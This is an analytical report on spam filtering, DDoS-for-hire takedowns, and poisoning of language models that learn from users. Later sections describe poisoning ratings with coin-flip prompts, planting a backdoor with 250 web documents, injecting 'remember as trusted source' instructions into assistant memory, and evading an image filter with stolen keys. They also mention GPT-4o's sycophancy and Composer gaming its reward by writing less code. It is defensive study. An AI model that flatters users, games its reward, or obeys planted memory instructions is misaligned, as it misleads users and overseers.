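If the 15 billion unwanted messages Gmail blocks each day are 99.9 percent of the total, about 15 million get through. Gmail had 3 billion users in March 2026, according to *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The average user would therefore have five unwanted messages blocked every day and receive one every 200 days. Google claims to block more than 99.9 percent, so the true number getting through should be lower.

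Many Gmail users would probably say they see more spam than that. Google can count a missed message only if it later learns that the message was spam, and many users don't report spam. Users also disagree about whether some messages, such as newsletters, are spam.

The percentage also gives every message equal weight. Hearn wrote that botnets send enormous amounts of spam, but that this spam is the easiest kind to filter. If a provider receives 999,000 crude pill advertisements and 1,000 carefully written scams, a filter that stops every advertisement but only half the scams still blocks 99.95 percent of the total.

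The figure also doesn't count legitimate messages marked as spam, so a filter that sent every message to the spam folder would score 100 percent. The researchers tested RETVec at a setting that misclassified 0.8 percent of legitimate messages. At that rate, someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would have about one a week marked as spam. Gmail's complete filter presumably does much better, but none of these announcements gives its error rate.

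Only Google measures these results, and outsiders have little to compare them with. In the 2008 Storm experiment, Gmail let through about one pharmacy message in 15,000, far fewer than the one in 1,000 that Google's 99.9 percent claim allows. But the experiment covered only one campaign, and it was the kind that filters handle best.

In 2013, Google's *An update on our war against account hijackers* said that less than 1 percent of spam reached an inbox. Google has made stronger claims since, but its published figures haven't changed since 2022, so they can't show whether Gmail has improved since then.

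Filters protect inboxes only while they are working. On 24 January 2026, a temporary fault made Gmail's servers repeat requests, which overloaded the spam-checking systems. Spam checks failed at high rates for four hours and 53 minutes, and Gmail put warnings on messages it had not scanned, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). At 15 billion unwanted messages a day, about 3 billion would have arrived during that time, though Google did not say how many went unchecked.

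### Whether filters also reduced spam volume

Even when spam gets through a filter, the disguises needed to avoid the filter can put customers off, which makes spam less profitable and can reduce its volume. Hearn described how spammers broke up their web links to hide them from Gmail and asked readers to put them back together. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and the spammers' profits fell.

According to Hearn, Gmail's defences had made spammers' older methods unprofitable by mid-2010. Some began breaking into accounts on a large scale and sending spam to the owners' contacts. Google gave the same explanation in 2013, saying that a message from someone the recipient knew was much more likely to get past the filter.

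The effort spammers put into hijacking accounts is good evidence that filters were hurting them. One attacker tried stolen passwords on a million Google accounts a day for weeks. Google responded by checking sign-ins for more than 120 signs of risk and asking for more proof of identity when one looked suspicious. By February 2013, the number of compromised accounts had fallen 99.7 percent from its 2011 peak.

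The timing also fits the worldwide peak in spam volume in mid-2010, but Gmail's filter is unlikely to have caused the decline by itself. Hearn spent very little time thinking about botnets, and the Storm results suggested that botnet operators would lose less from a better filter at Gmail than from ordinary filters at poorly protected domains. Kaspersky's view that filters had become almost universal by 2012 fits the Storm results better. SpamIt's troubles with card payments had also begun by the end of 2009, so filters were not the only pressure on spammers' income.

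Better filters can also lead spammers to send more messages. *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) models spammers who choose how many messages to send to each mailbox. In the model, each potential buyer makes at most one purchase a year, so further messages earn little once most of them have bought something. With a better filter, fewer of them have bought something, so it can be worth sending more messages.

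The table applies their model to the simplest case, with one spammer and the same filter for everyone. The values are invented. One mailbox in 10,000 belongs to a potential buyer who would spend $100, each message that reaches a potential buyer's inbox has a 5 percent chance of making the sale, and sending costs $10 per million messages.

| Share of spam the filter lets through | Messages sent per mailbox per year | Messages reaching each inbox per year |
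|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77 | 77 |
| 10% | 319 | 32 |
| 5% | 367 | 18 |
| 3% | 280 | 8 |
| 2% | 25 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |

Inbox spam falls at every step, but spam volume rises almost fivefold before it collapses. In this case, a slightly better filter increases volume whenever the first message sent to a mailbox earns more than about 2.7 times what it costs to send. With ten competing spammers, the first message has to earn more than about 11 times its cost. Raising the cost of sending reduces volume in every version of the model.

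The model might explain why spam volume rose for years while filters improved, and why it later fell. But nobody has measured how close real spammers were to the turning point. In the model, a filter's accuracy also doesn't depend on how much spam arrives. Reshef, who worked for the anti-spam company Blue Security, and Solan acknowledged that sending more spam makes a spammer easier to identify. This is especially true of Gmail, where every extra message can attract another spam report.

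### Why the filter depends on measures outside it

Gmail's reputation system needed a way to identify senders. In 2006, Gmail used the authentication standards then available and, where a domain had published no record, guessed whether the sending machine belonged to that domain. According to Metro's account of Google's figures, Gmail could link about 74 percent of legitimate mail to a domain, but only about 40 percent of spam.

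User reports are useful only if most of them come from real people. Gmail accounts are free, so spammers opened their own and used them to mark their mail as "not spam". Between about 2006 and 2010, much of Gmail's anti-spam work therefore went into preventing automated sign-ups. Hearn said this raised the black-market price of a thousand accounts from about $25 to about $100. The price was hard to raise much further because Google let applicants who looked suspicious verify themselves with a phone number, and at that price sellers could afford to buy SIM cards in bulk. By 2015, Google reported that it had made accounts another 30 to 40 percent more expensive.

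When spammers began advertising pages on free hosting services, Google connected its spam filter to its own hosting systems, which then removed pages whose links had a bad reputation. The first version was too slow, so Hearn built a faster one.

These connections make it impossible to say how much of Gmail's success is due to the filter alone. Google also considered filtering insufficient. In its 2015 post, it listed spam filters among the defences that "create an arms race", because criminals adapt or find systems that are still vulnerable. It said it would also try to disrupt the infrastructure and payments that made abuse profitable.

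## Payment pressure and takedowns against DDoS-for-hire services

Researchers and police have also tried disrupting payments and seizing infrastructure against DDoS-for-hire services, or booters. These services sell distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic to knock it offline. Customers pay for a subscription, usually $10 to $300 a month, and order attacks through a simple web form.

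Booters are a useful test of the findings about spam because the interventions against them were further apart in time. Spammers lost SpamIt, Rustock and some of their banks within about a year, whereas PayPal acted against booters in 2014 and 2015, and police made the large seizures in 2018, 2022 and 2023.

### Closing booters' PayPal accounts

In 2014 most booters relied on PayPal. A dedicated merchant account for card payments would have cost them about $25,000 to $50,000 in capital, fees and potential fines, according to *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015). Asylum Stresser, an established booter whose database leaked, earned only about $2,100 a month, 99.4 percent of it through PayPal.

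The researchers monitored 23 fairly stable booters. From 22 April 2014, their software followed each booter's checkout to PayPal's site and recorded which account would receive the money, but did not complete a payment. After about six weeks, they began reporting the accounts and the booters' domains to PayPal. PayPal investigated, froze the money in accounts that had broken its terms, and did its own search for other booters' accounts.

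A booter's PayPal account lasted nearly eight days on average before the reports began and a little over three afterwards. The share of booters that were online and able to take PayPal fell from 70–80 percent to about half within two days, and later varied between 10 and 30 percent. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and the operators of some closed booters blamed the money they had lost in frozen accounts.

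After the reports began, one booter avoided long interruptions by using 22 payment accounts, twice as many as before, and using each for less than two days on average. Karami and colleagues argued that booters would not have kept risking frozen balances if other payment methods had worked as well.

The study had no comparison group, and booters often close for other reasons, so PayPal may not have caused all seven closures. But the sample left out any booter that gave up PayPal as soon as the reports began, which would make the intervention look less effective than it was. Monitoring ended after about seven weeks, too soon to show whether the damage lasted.

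### How many customers switched to Bitcoin

*Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyzes a leaked database from vDOS, one of the most successful booters. It reports that vDOS earned over $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks between July 2014 and July 2016, the period the database covers. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported the paper's main findings.

PayPal's action began to hurt vDOS in August 2015, when the service's PayPal income fell by $12,458, or 44 percent, from its average over the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, replacing about half of the loss. vDOS then tried other card payment processors, which brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 the following June. Total income fell from a peak of more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000.

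*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, cites the vDOS study's finding that only 11 percent of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) also concluded in *Undermining Cybercrime* that users of regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. Some of the other 89 percent would have let their subscriptions lapse anyway, so 89 percent overstates the share of these customers that vDOS lost because of PayPal.

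vDOS's Bitcoin income nevertheless seems to have roughly doubled, from about $9,000 a month before the intervention to nearly $20,000 at the end. Former PayPal customers probably can't account for all of that increase, so vDOS was probably also finding new customers willing to pay in Bitcoin.

Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin from the start, and fewer than 2 percent of the people who registered bought a subscription, compared with 15 percent at Asylum Stresser and 23 percent at a third booter, both of which accepted PayPal. In 42 of Lizard Stresser's 225 support tickets, a user asked to pay by PayPal. But its leaked records cover only two weeks, and news coverage of the group behind it may have attracted visitors who never meant to buy anything.

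Ordinary shoppers also dislike changing how they pay. *On the Rise of Payment Firms* (Berg, 2022) reports that about a quarter of customers at a lawful online retailer gave up a purchase when their preferred payment method was not readily available. This share is far below 89 percent, but it measures single purchases rather than customers' behaviour over many months. Bitcoin was also much less familiar than the alternative payment methods at an ordinary shop.

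Attacks launched through vDOS fell from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. The attack records are incomplete, but a fall of this size is plausible given the loss of income.

The effect on the operators' earnings is less clear. An anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that PayPal had been freezing booters' accounts for years, so the owners usually received less than half of the money. If vDOS had been losing half of its PayPal income, its owners would have kept about $23,000 a month before August 2015, not much more than they earned at the end. Bitcoin left them with fewer customers, but nobody could freeze the payments.

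vDOS had very low costs, so it could survive on half its former income. Collier and colleagues thought it probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators in September 2016. The wider trade also recovered. The researchers' count of attacks was flat until the start of 2017 and then rose steadily for two years. In their model, the underlying growth was about 1 percent a week, or roughly two thirds a year.

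### The seizures of December 2018

That count came from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. Booters often send small requests to misconfigured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The centre runs decoys called honeypots that look like misconfigured servers and record the victims' addresses from the forged requests. Collier and colleagues also used the running totals of attacks that many booters publish to attract customers.

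Their statistical model estimates how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year. They found five periods with significantly fewer attacks than expected, each beginning near a known event.

| Event | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closed its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentenced a man for offences connected with vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
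| Police seized the booter Webstresser | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentenced an author of the Mirai botnet, and other events | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seized 15 domains | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Because the researchers first looked for drops in attacks and then matched them to events, some of the matches could be coincidences. For example, it would be surprising if the sentencing of another botnet creator had reduced attacks by more than the FBI's action against these services.

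The evidence that the FBI's operation reduced attacks is stronger. It took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest, and the booters' own attack totals fell at the same time as the honeypots' counts. Attacks on the United States fell by 49 percent, while those on France hardly changed, perhaps because many French customers used French-language booters. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp and colleagues studied the same seizures using traffic from large networks and found a smaller reduction. Collier and colleagues suggested this was because that study covered only four months and could not account for seasonal changes.

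The third large booter survived and ended up with about 60 percent of the recovering market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a much cheaper measure aimed at customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

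### The two waves of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. It seized another 13 domains in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They worked with the police, who redirected visitors from the seized domains to a page the researchers ran. They also followed the booters' Telegram channels, where operators announced new addresses.

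| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost domains | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |

The second wave looks like a complete failure partly because nine of its 11 targets had already come back after the first. Most of the less committed operators had gone by then, so a higher return rate was to be expected. The nine also had practice at returning, and half of them were back online within about an hour of registering a new domain.

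Booters that reopened on new sites received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than their seized sites had, even though most of the new sites had almost the same names. Some operators gave up, and one offered his booter's source code for sale. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so customers must have found other booters or other ways to attack. Two services responsible for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves, and small new booters accounted for most of the recovery.

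Vu and colleagues looked for a fall in attacks in four datasets: the Cambridge honeypots, a second honeypot network called AmpPot, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the booters' own attack totals. The table shows their model's estimates as percentages. Results in brackets were not statistically significant. UDP attacks include the reflected kind that booters often sell, while TCP attacks use other methods.

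| Data | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots (UDP) | −39% | (+27%) | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots (UDP) | −43% | (−33%) | (+24%) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | −16% | (+3%) | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | (−1%) | (+3%) | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | (0%) | (−9%) |

The police takedown may not have caused the whole fall in December 2022. The last column shows that in two of the four data sets, UDP attacks had fallen about as much a year earlier, when there was no takedown. The evidence that the first wave reduced attacks therefore comes mainly from AmpPot and the booters' own totals. Vu and colleagues acknowledged that the measured falls may include an ordinary Christmas decline, in which case the takedown's effect was smaller.

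The second wave's effect is uncertain. The AmpPot figures are compatible with anything from a 58 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, but the more precise Netscout and self-reported figures make a large fall unlikely.

The first wave's effect lasted at most about six weeks. Vu and colleagues wrote that attacks had taken about as long to recover in 2018, although the recovery time in the earlier study's estimate was ten weeks or more. Either way, seizing about four times as many domains as in 2018, in two waves five months apart, did not produce a longer fall in attacks.

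The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. The NCA set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive soon after their peak. On HackForums, people had begun to talk more about the risk of arrest and to assume less often that booters were legal. That change came after years of arrests, warnings and seizures, so it can't be attributed to the fake sites alone.

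Police have continued to seize booters, taking down 27 in December 2024. In a later operation they closed six more and arrested four alleged administrators in Poland, according to SC Media's *Global crackdown disrupts DDoS-for-Hire services*. News headlines listed by the security company Aviatrix report the seizure of 53 domains and emails to 75,000 people in April 2026. The Cambridge researchers do not expect booters to disappear. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says it would be enough if booters stopped being easy tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals.

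### Where booters differ from spammers

Attacks recovered after the seizures because customers could switch to a rival, which is much the same reason that spam recovered after McColo went offline. None of the booter takedowns had a lasting effect like that of the Rustock seizure. One likely reason is that Rustock's operators lost control of hundreds of thousands of infected computers, which would have taken a long time to replace. A booter that loses its domain can keep its attack servers. Most of the booters that Karami and colleagues studied rented their attack servers, and a powerful server cost $300 to $500 a month.

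The longest fall in attacks followed the closure of HackForums' booter section, where sellers advertised and customers compared them. Spam has no close equivalent to that section, because spammers send their advertisements to people who were not looking for them.

Losing a convenient payment method badly hurt both trades, but for different reasons. Large pharmacy programs could afford another bank account, and many found one. Most booters could not, so they had to use Bitcoin or keep opening PayPal accounts. But a pharmacy program spent most of its revenue on costs such as pills and commissions, so it could withstand a much smaller fall in sales than vDOS, whose income was almost all profit.

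Bitcoin also worked better for booters than for the counterfeit-software shops that tried it. Perhaps people who hire attackers are more willing to learn an unfamiliar payment method than people looking for a cheap copy of Windows. Booters helped their customers by linking to services that sold bitcoins for card or PayPal payments. Those services still depended on regulated payment companies, but a payment company would have seen only the purchase of bitcoins, not what the buyer wanted them for.

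Closing PayPal accounts therefore worked best while booters still relied on them. Booters have since moved largely to cryptocurrency, so payment companies have fewer accounts to close. The figures on customers' reluctance to switch payment methods come from 2014 to 2016, and new customers may never have paid for a booter with anything but cryptocurrency.

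## How well language models that learn from users resist manipulation

Spammers sent false reports to Gmail's learning filters, and users can likewise give false feedback to a language model that learns from them. The model can go wrong in many more ways than a filter, which only has to decide whether a message is spam. Researchers have used a few hundred examples to plant false statements and hidden behaviour in models, though so far mostly in small ones under laboratory conditions.

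### Four ways a released model changes

Users can influence a model most directly when it is trained on their ratings. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In April 2025 it added these ratings to the reward signals it uses in reinforcement learning, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training as a possible use of ratings of its chatbot, Claude.

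A model can also learn from what people do with its output. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the code editor Cursor trained its suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), each training cycle collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use and turns users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

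The cycle may have changed since then. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor's product was called Grok Build by the end of November.

Developers also retrain models on text from the public web and from users' conversations. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, and even then may use conversations they have rated, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced a similar policy for its coding assistant, Copilot, from 24 April 2026. The policy covers individuals who don't opt out, but not business accounts.

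Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot save facts and instructions from one conversation in memory and use them in later ones, without changing the model's weights. A false memory affects only the user whose assistant stored it, whereas a change to shared weights can affect every user.

All four routes are in commercial use in late 2026, but updates as frequent as Cursor's are unusual. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, so the company had much longer to examine each one.

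### Planting a false answer with ratings

An attacker who can only rate a model's answers must first get it to write a false answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) told the model to flip an imaginary coin and reply that a "wag" is an African jungle animal if it landed heads, or that no such species exists if it landed tails. A simulated user approved the false answers and disapproved of the true ones. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones and trained the model on all of them.

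Their main training method, KTO, tries to reduce this loss for each rated answer:

**Loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))**

- f is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down.
- r is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model.
- z measures how far training has moved the model's answers overall.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to r.
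- σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training on a thumbs up makes the approved answer more likely. If the model was already certain to give that answer, the rating has no effect because the probability can't rise. If the model never gives the answer, the attacker has nothing to approve. The coin flip in the attacker's prompt keeps the probability between these extremes. GPT-5, which the researchers used only to test the prompt, gave the false answer 43 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 465 prompts to collect 200 false answers.

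The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer after training. For the invented animal, it shows results from the more effective version of the attack, which added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompt.

| Planted content | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
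|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% (5% before) | Back to its original answers |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Back to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The two-choice results are less alarming than they look. Guessing would produce the false answer half the time, and without the added question, the attack on the invented animal produced it only 51 percent of the time. The model no longer favored the true answer, but it had not clearly learned the false one. When it could answer freely, it ignored the planted facts even with 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time.

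The insecure code is more worrying. In 60 percent of its solutions, the model wrote code that switched off the check that a program is connected to the right server. Hillel and colleagues suggested that it is easier to strengthen a skill a model already has than to make the model contradict facts it has learned.

Diluting the false ratings didn't help much. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time.

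The study used simulated users and small open models, with no filter on the ratings and no limit on how many one person could submit. It is good evidence that ratings can change what a model says as well as its tone, but it doesn't show that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many web documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

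Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

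When the training text included 250 poisoned documents, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of that text.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length, which few attackers could get into a training set. An attacker can easily publish 250 documents, although the developer still has to collect them for training. Souly and colleagues cited an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27 percent of one widely used training set.

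The researchers also tried a more dangerous backdoor at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

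The result is limited because even the largest model was small by commercial standards, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors from web text survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. How quickly it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

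### Companies that wrote to assistants' memory

Companies have already tried to manipulate assistants outside the laboratory. A web link can open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, and some companies put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Each prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. Free software for making the buttons was marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

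Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and it noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. A user who suspects a problem can also read the saved memories and delete one, which is impossible with a model's weights. But the motive was the same as in most spam, and every company Microsoft found was a real business rather than a criminal gang.

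### What defences inside the model can do

A developer can filter out suspicious examples before the model learns from them. The gibberish documents should be easy to catch, because a program can measure how improbable each text is and discard the most improbable. A well-written false article would pass that test. A filter could also look for prompts that dictate the model's reply, as the coin prompts did, but Hillel and colleagues used several wordings, including ones with a random number and a game, and mixing them worked slightly better than repeating one. Souly and colleagues pointed to research in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data, so a filter looking for that response would have found nothing.

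Filtering has had some success in protecting memory from manipulation. In Copilot, Microsoft blocks known manipulation patterns and separates the user's instructions from outside text. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported attacks, but it was judging its own product and gave no success rate.

The largest improvement in these studies came from replacing the KTO training method with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. After DPO training on the same poisoned data about the invented animal, the model gave the attacker's answer to about 11 percent of two-choice questions, compared with 65 percent under KTO. If the 11 percent figure is instead an increase in percentage points over the original model, the total is 16 percent. Hillel and colleagues called the effects comparable and took the result as a sign that both methods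 are vulnerable. Both are vulnerable, but a reduction this large is still useful. The researchers did not try to adapt the attack to DPO, so an attack designed for it could shrink the advantage.

A developer can limit each source's influence by counting only a few ratings from each account or a few documents from each website. The backdoor study gives some reason to think this could work, since 100 documents failed where 250 succeeded. The limit has to be a fixed number of documents, not a percentage of the training text, because a cap of 0.001 percent per source would have allowed about 1,500 poisoned documents for the largest model.

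**Robust aggregation** combines contributions so that a few bad ones can't determine the result. Suppose ten groups of users each push the same model weight up, nine of them by 1 and the attacker's group by 1,000. The average push is 100.9, but the median is still 1.

The median protects against extreme values, but the coin attack works without them. Hardly anyone else asks about wags, so the attacker's few hundred ratings make up most of the ratings on that subject. Hillel and colleagues thought that diluting the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones failed for a similar reason, because ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract the attacker's.

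Another version of robust aggregation sets a provable minimum on the number of poisoned documents needed to change an answer. The developer divides the training documents into 1,001 parts, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned document lands in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the right answer would have won by 800 votes to 201, an attacker with 250 documents can only narrow the result to 550 to 451. Changing the answer would take at least 300 documents.

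The guarantee requires dividing the training data among many models, which leaves little for each. If 260 billion tokens were divided among 1,001 models, each would get about 260 million, whereas the smallest training set in the backdoor study had 6 billion. The method therefore suits small classifiers much better than chatbots.

**Testing before release.** Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of coding tests and releases it only if the results show no serious decline. Its staff also monitor live behaviour, which is how they noticed that Composer had begun asking users questions to avoid risky edits. The reward penalised bad edits but not missing ones, so Composer scored higher by writing less code. Staff changed the reward, and the behaviour stabilised. No user had tried to cause this problem, and Jackson and colleagues did not discuss users who might try to cause one.

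In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. A new reward based on users' ratings probably contributed, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the update did well in automated tests. The small group of users who tried it also liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

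OpenAI noticed the model's sycophancy within two days of completing the release and needed about another day to restore the old version. Training in separate versions has the advantage that a company can go back, provided that someone notices the fault. Sycophancy was obvious to millions of users, but a backdoor is invisible to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks don't help much in finding hidden faults. When Hillel and colleagues inserted false facts directly into the training data, the model's score on a general-knowledge test only fell from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

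All these kinds of defence have generally done much better against known attacks than against attackers who study the defence and change their methods.

### The price of enough accounts

As with false reports to a spam filter, a limit per account means that the attacker has to buy more accounts. The cost is:

**Cost = R × p ÷ (c × s)**

- R is the number of false ratings the attack needs.
- p is the price of an account.
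- c is the number of ratings the developer accepts from each account.
- s is the share of purchased accounts that work.

If each account could submit only one rating and none failed, an attacker would need 200 accounts to submit the 200 poisoned examples in the main rating experiments. A reasonable starting point for estimating the price of an account is what sellers charge to receive the text message that many websites use to verify a new user. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

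Nobody outside the companies knows how many false ratings it would take to manipulate a commercial model, so the table includes larger attacks. The last two rows assume that an update uses 10 million ratings and that the attacker needs a fixed share of them, either 1 or 10 percent. About 1 percent was enough to plant the false financial news, and the main experiments used 10 percent.

| False ratings needed | Accounts | Cost at the Russian price ($0.08) | Cost at the US price ($0.26) | Cost at the Japanese price ($4.93) |
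|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | $16 | $52 | $986 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | $400 | $1,300 | $24,650 |
| 1% of 10 million | 100,000 | $8,000 | $26,000 | $493,000 |
| 10% of 10 million | 1,000,000 | $80,000 | $260,000 | $4.93 million |

Failed purchases raise the cost somewhat. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If an attacker had to pay for failures too, 200 working accounts at the American price would cost about $248 from the first seller and at most $58 from the second.

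The true price for ChatGPT may be lower than any in the table. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a new ChatGPT account no longer needs a phone number. An attacker would still have to create the accounts without OpenAI noticing, and the table doesn't count that labour or any accounts OpenAI closes.

Better training can make the attack more expensive by raising R. If a method tolerates ten times as many false ratings, the attacker has to buy ten times as many accounts. But the cost is also proportional to p, which training doesn't affect. Verification costs about 60 times as much in Japan as in Russia, and the Cambridge researchers attribute high prices like Japan's to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. An attacker will buy from the cheapest country whose accounts the developer accepts. Stricter checks don't always prevent the sale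 of accounts, since DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a site selling TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's identity check.

The formula also assumes the developer can tell which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic separates ratings from the user's identity before using them. This protects privacy, but it means Anthropic would have to apply any per-account limit before that step or keep an anonymous label for each account.

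Web text doesn't come from user accounts, but a developer could limit how many documents it accepts from each domain. If the limit were one, the backdoor attack would need 250 domains, which would cost between $25 and $2,500 at the prices spammers paid around 2010.

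## Accounts, lawsuits, payments and verified identity as controls around language models

Since 2024, AI companies and American officials have tried measures much like those once used against spammers. Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to AI services, Anthropic banned networks of fraudulent accounts, and state attorneys general asked payment firms to cut off sellers of sexual deepfake tools. Nearly all of these cases concern misuse of a model rather than corruption of its learning, but they are still useful evidence because anyone who wants to corrupt a model through its users also needs accounts.

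### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a secret code that software sends with each request to prove that the customer may use the service. According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 distributed a program called de3u, which had a simple form for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model. A relay server then passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached.

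Microsoft already required customers to give accurate names and contact details and meet eligibility rules, but the thieves avoided these checks by using the keys of businesses that had passed them. De3u also showed users when Microsoft's content filter had rejected a request, which helped them find wording that got through. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

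In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft sued partly under the Lanham Act, the trademark law it had used against Rustock. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of the group began blaming each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Others published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

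Microsoft identified these defendants within months, whereas it was still offering a reward for Rustock's operators four months after the Rustock seizure. But its evidence that this later seizure disrupted the group was the group's alarmed reaction. It gave no figures for how many prohibited images people made before and after the later seizure.

The trade in stolen access continued. About a year later, Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* described a business that found poorly protected AI systems and resold access to them. Its operators tested each system within two to eight hours of scanning it, according to SecurityWeek, and their marketplace offered more than 30 models. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reported discounts of 40 to 60 percent. This was probably a different group, in which case customers who lost one supplier could go to another, as spammers did after Srizbi.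 The marketplace accepted PayPal, so a payment company could have made its business harder.

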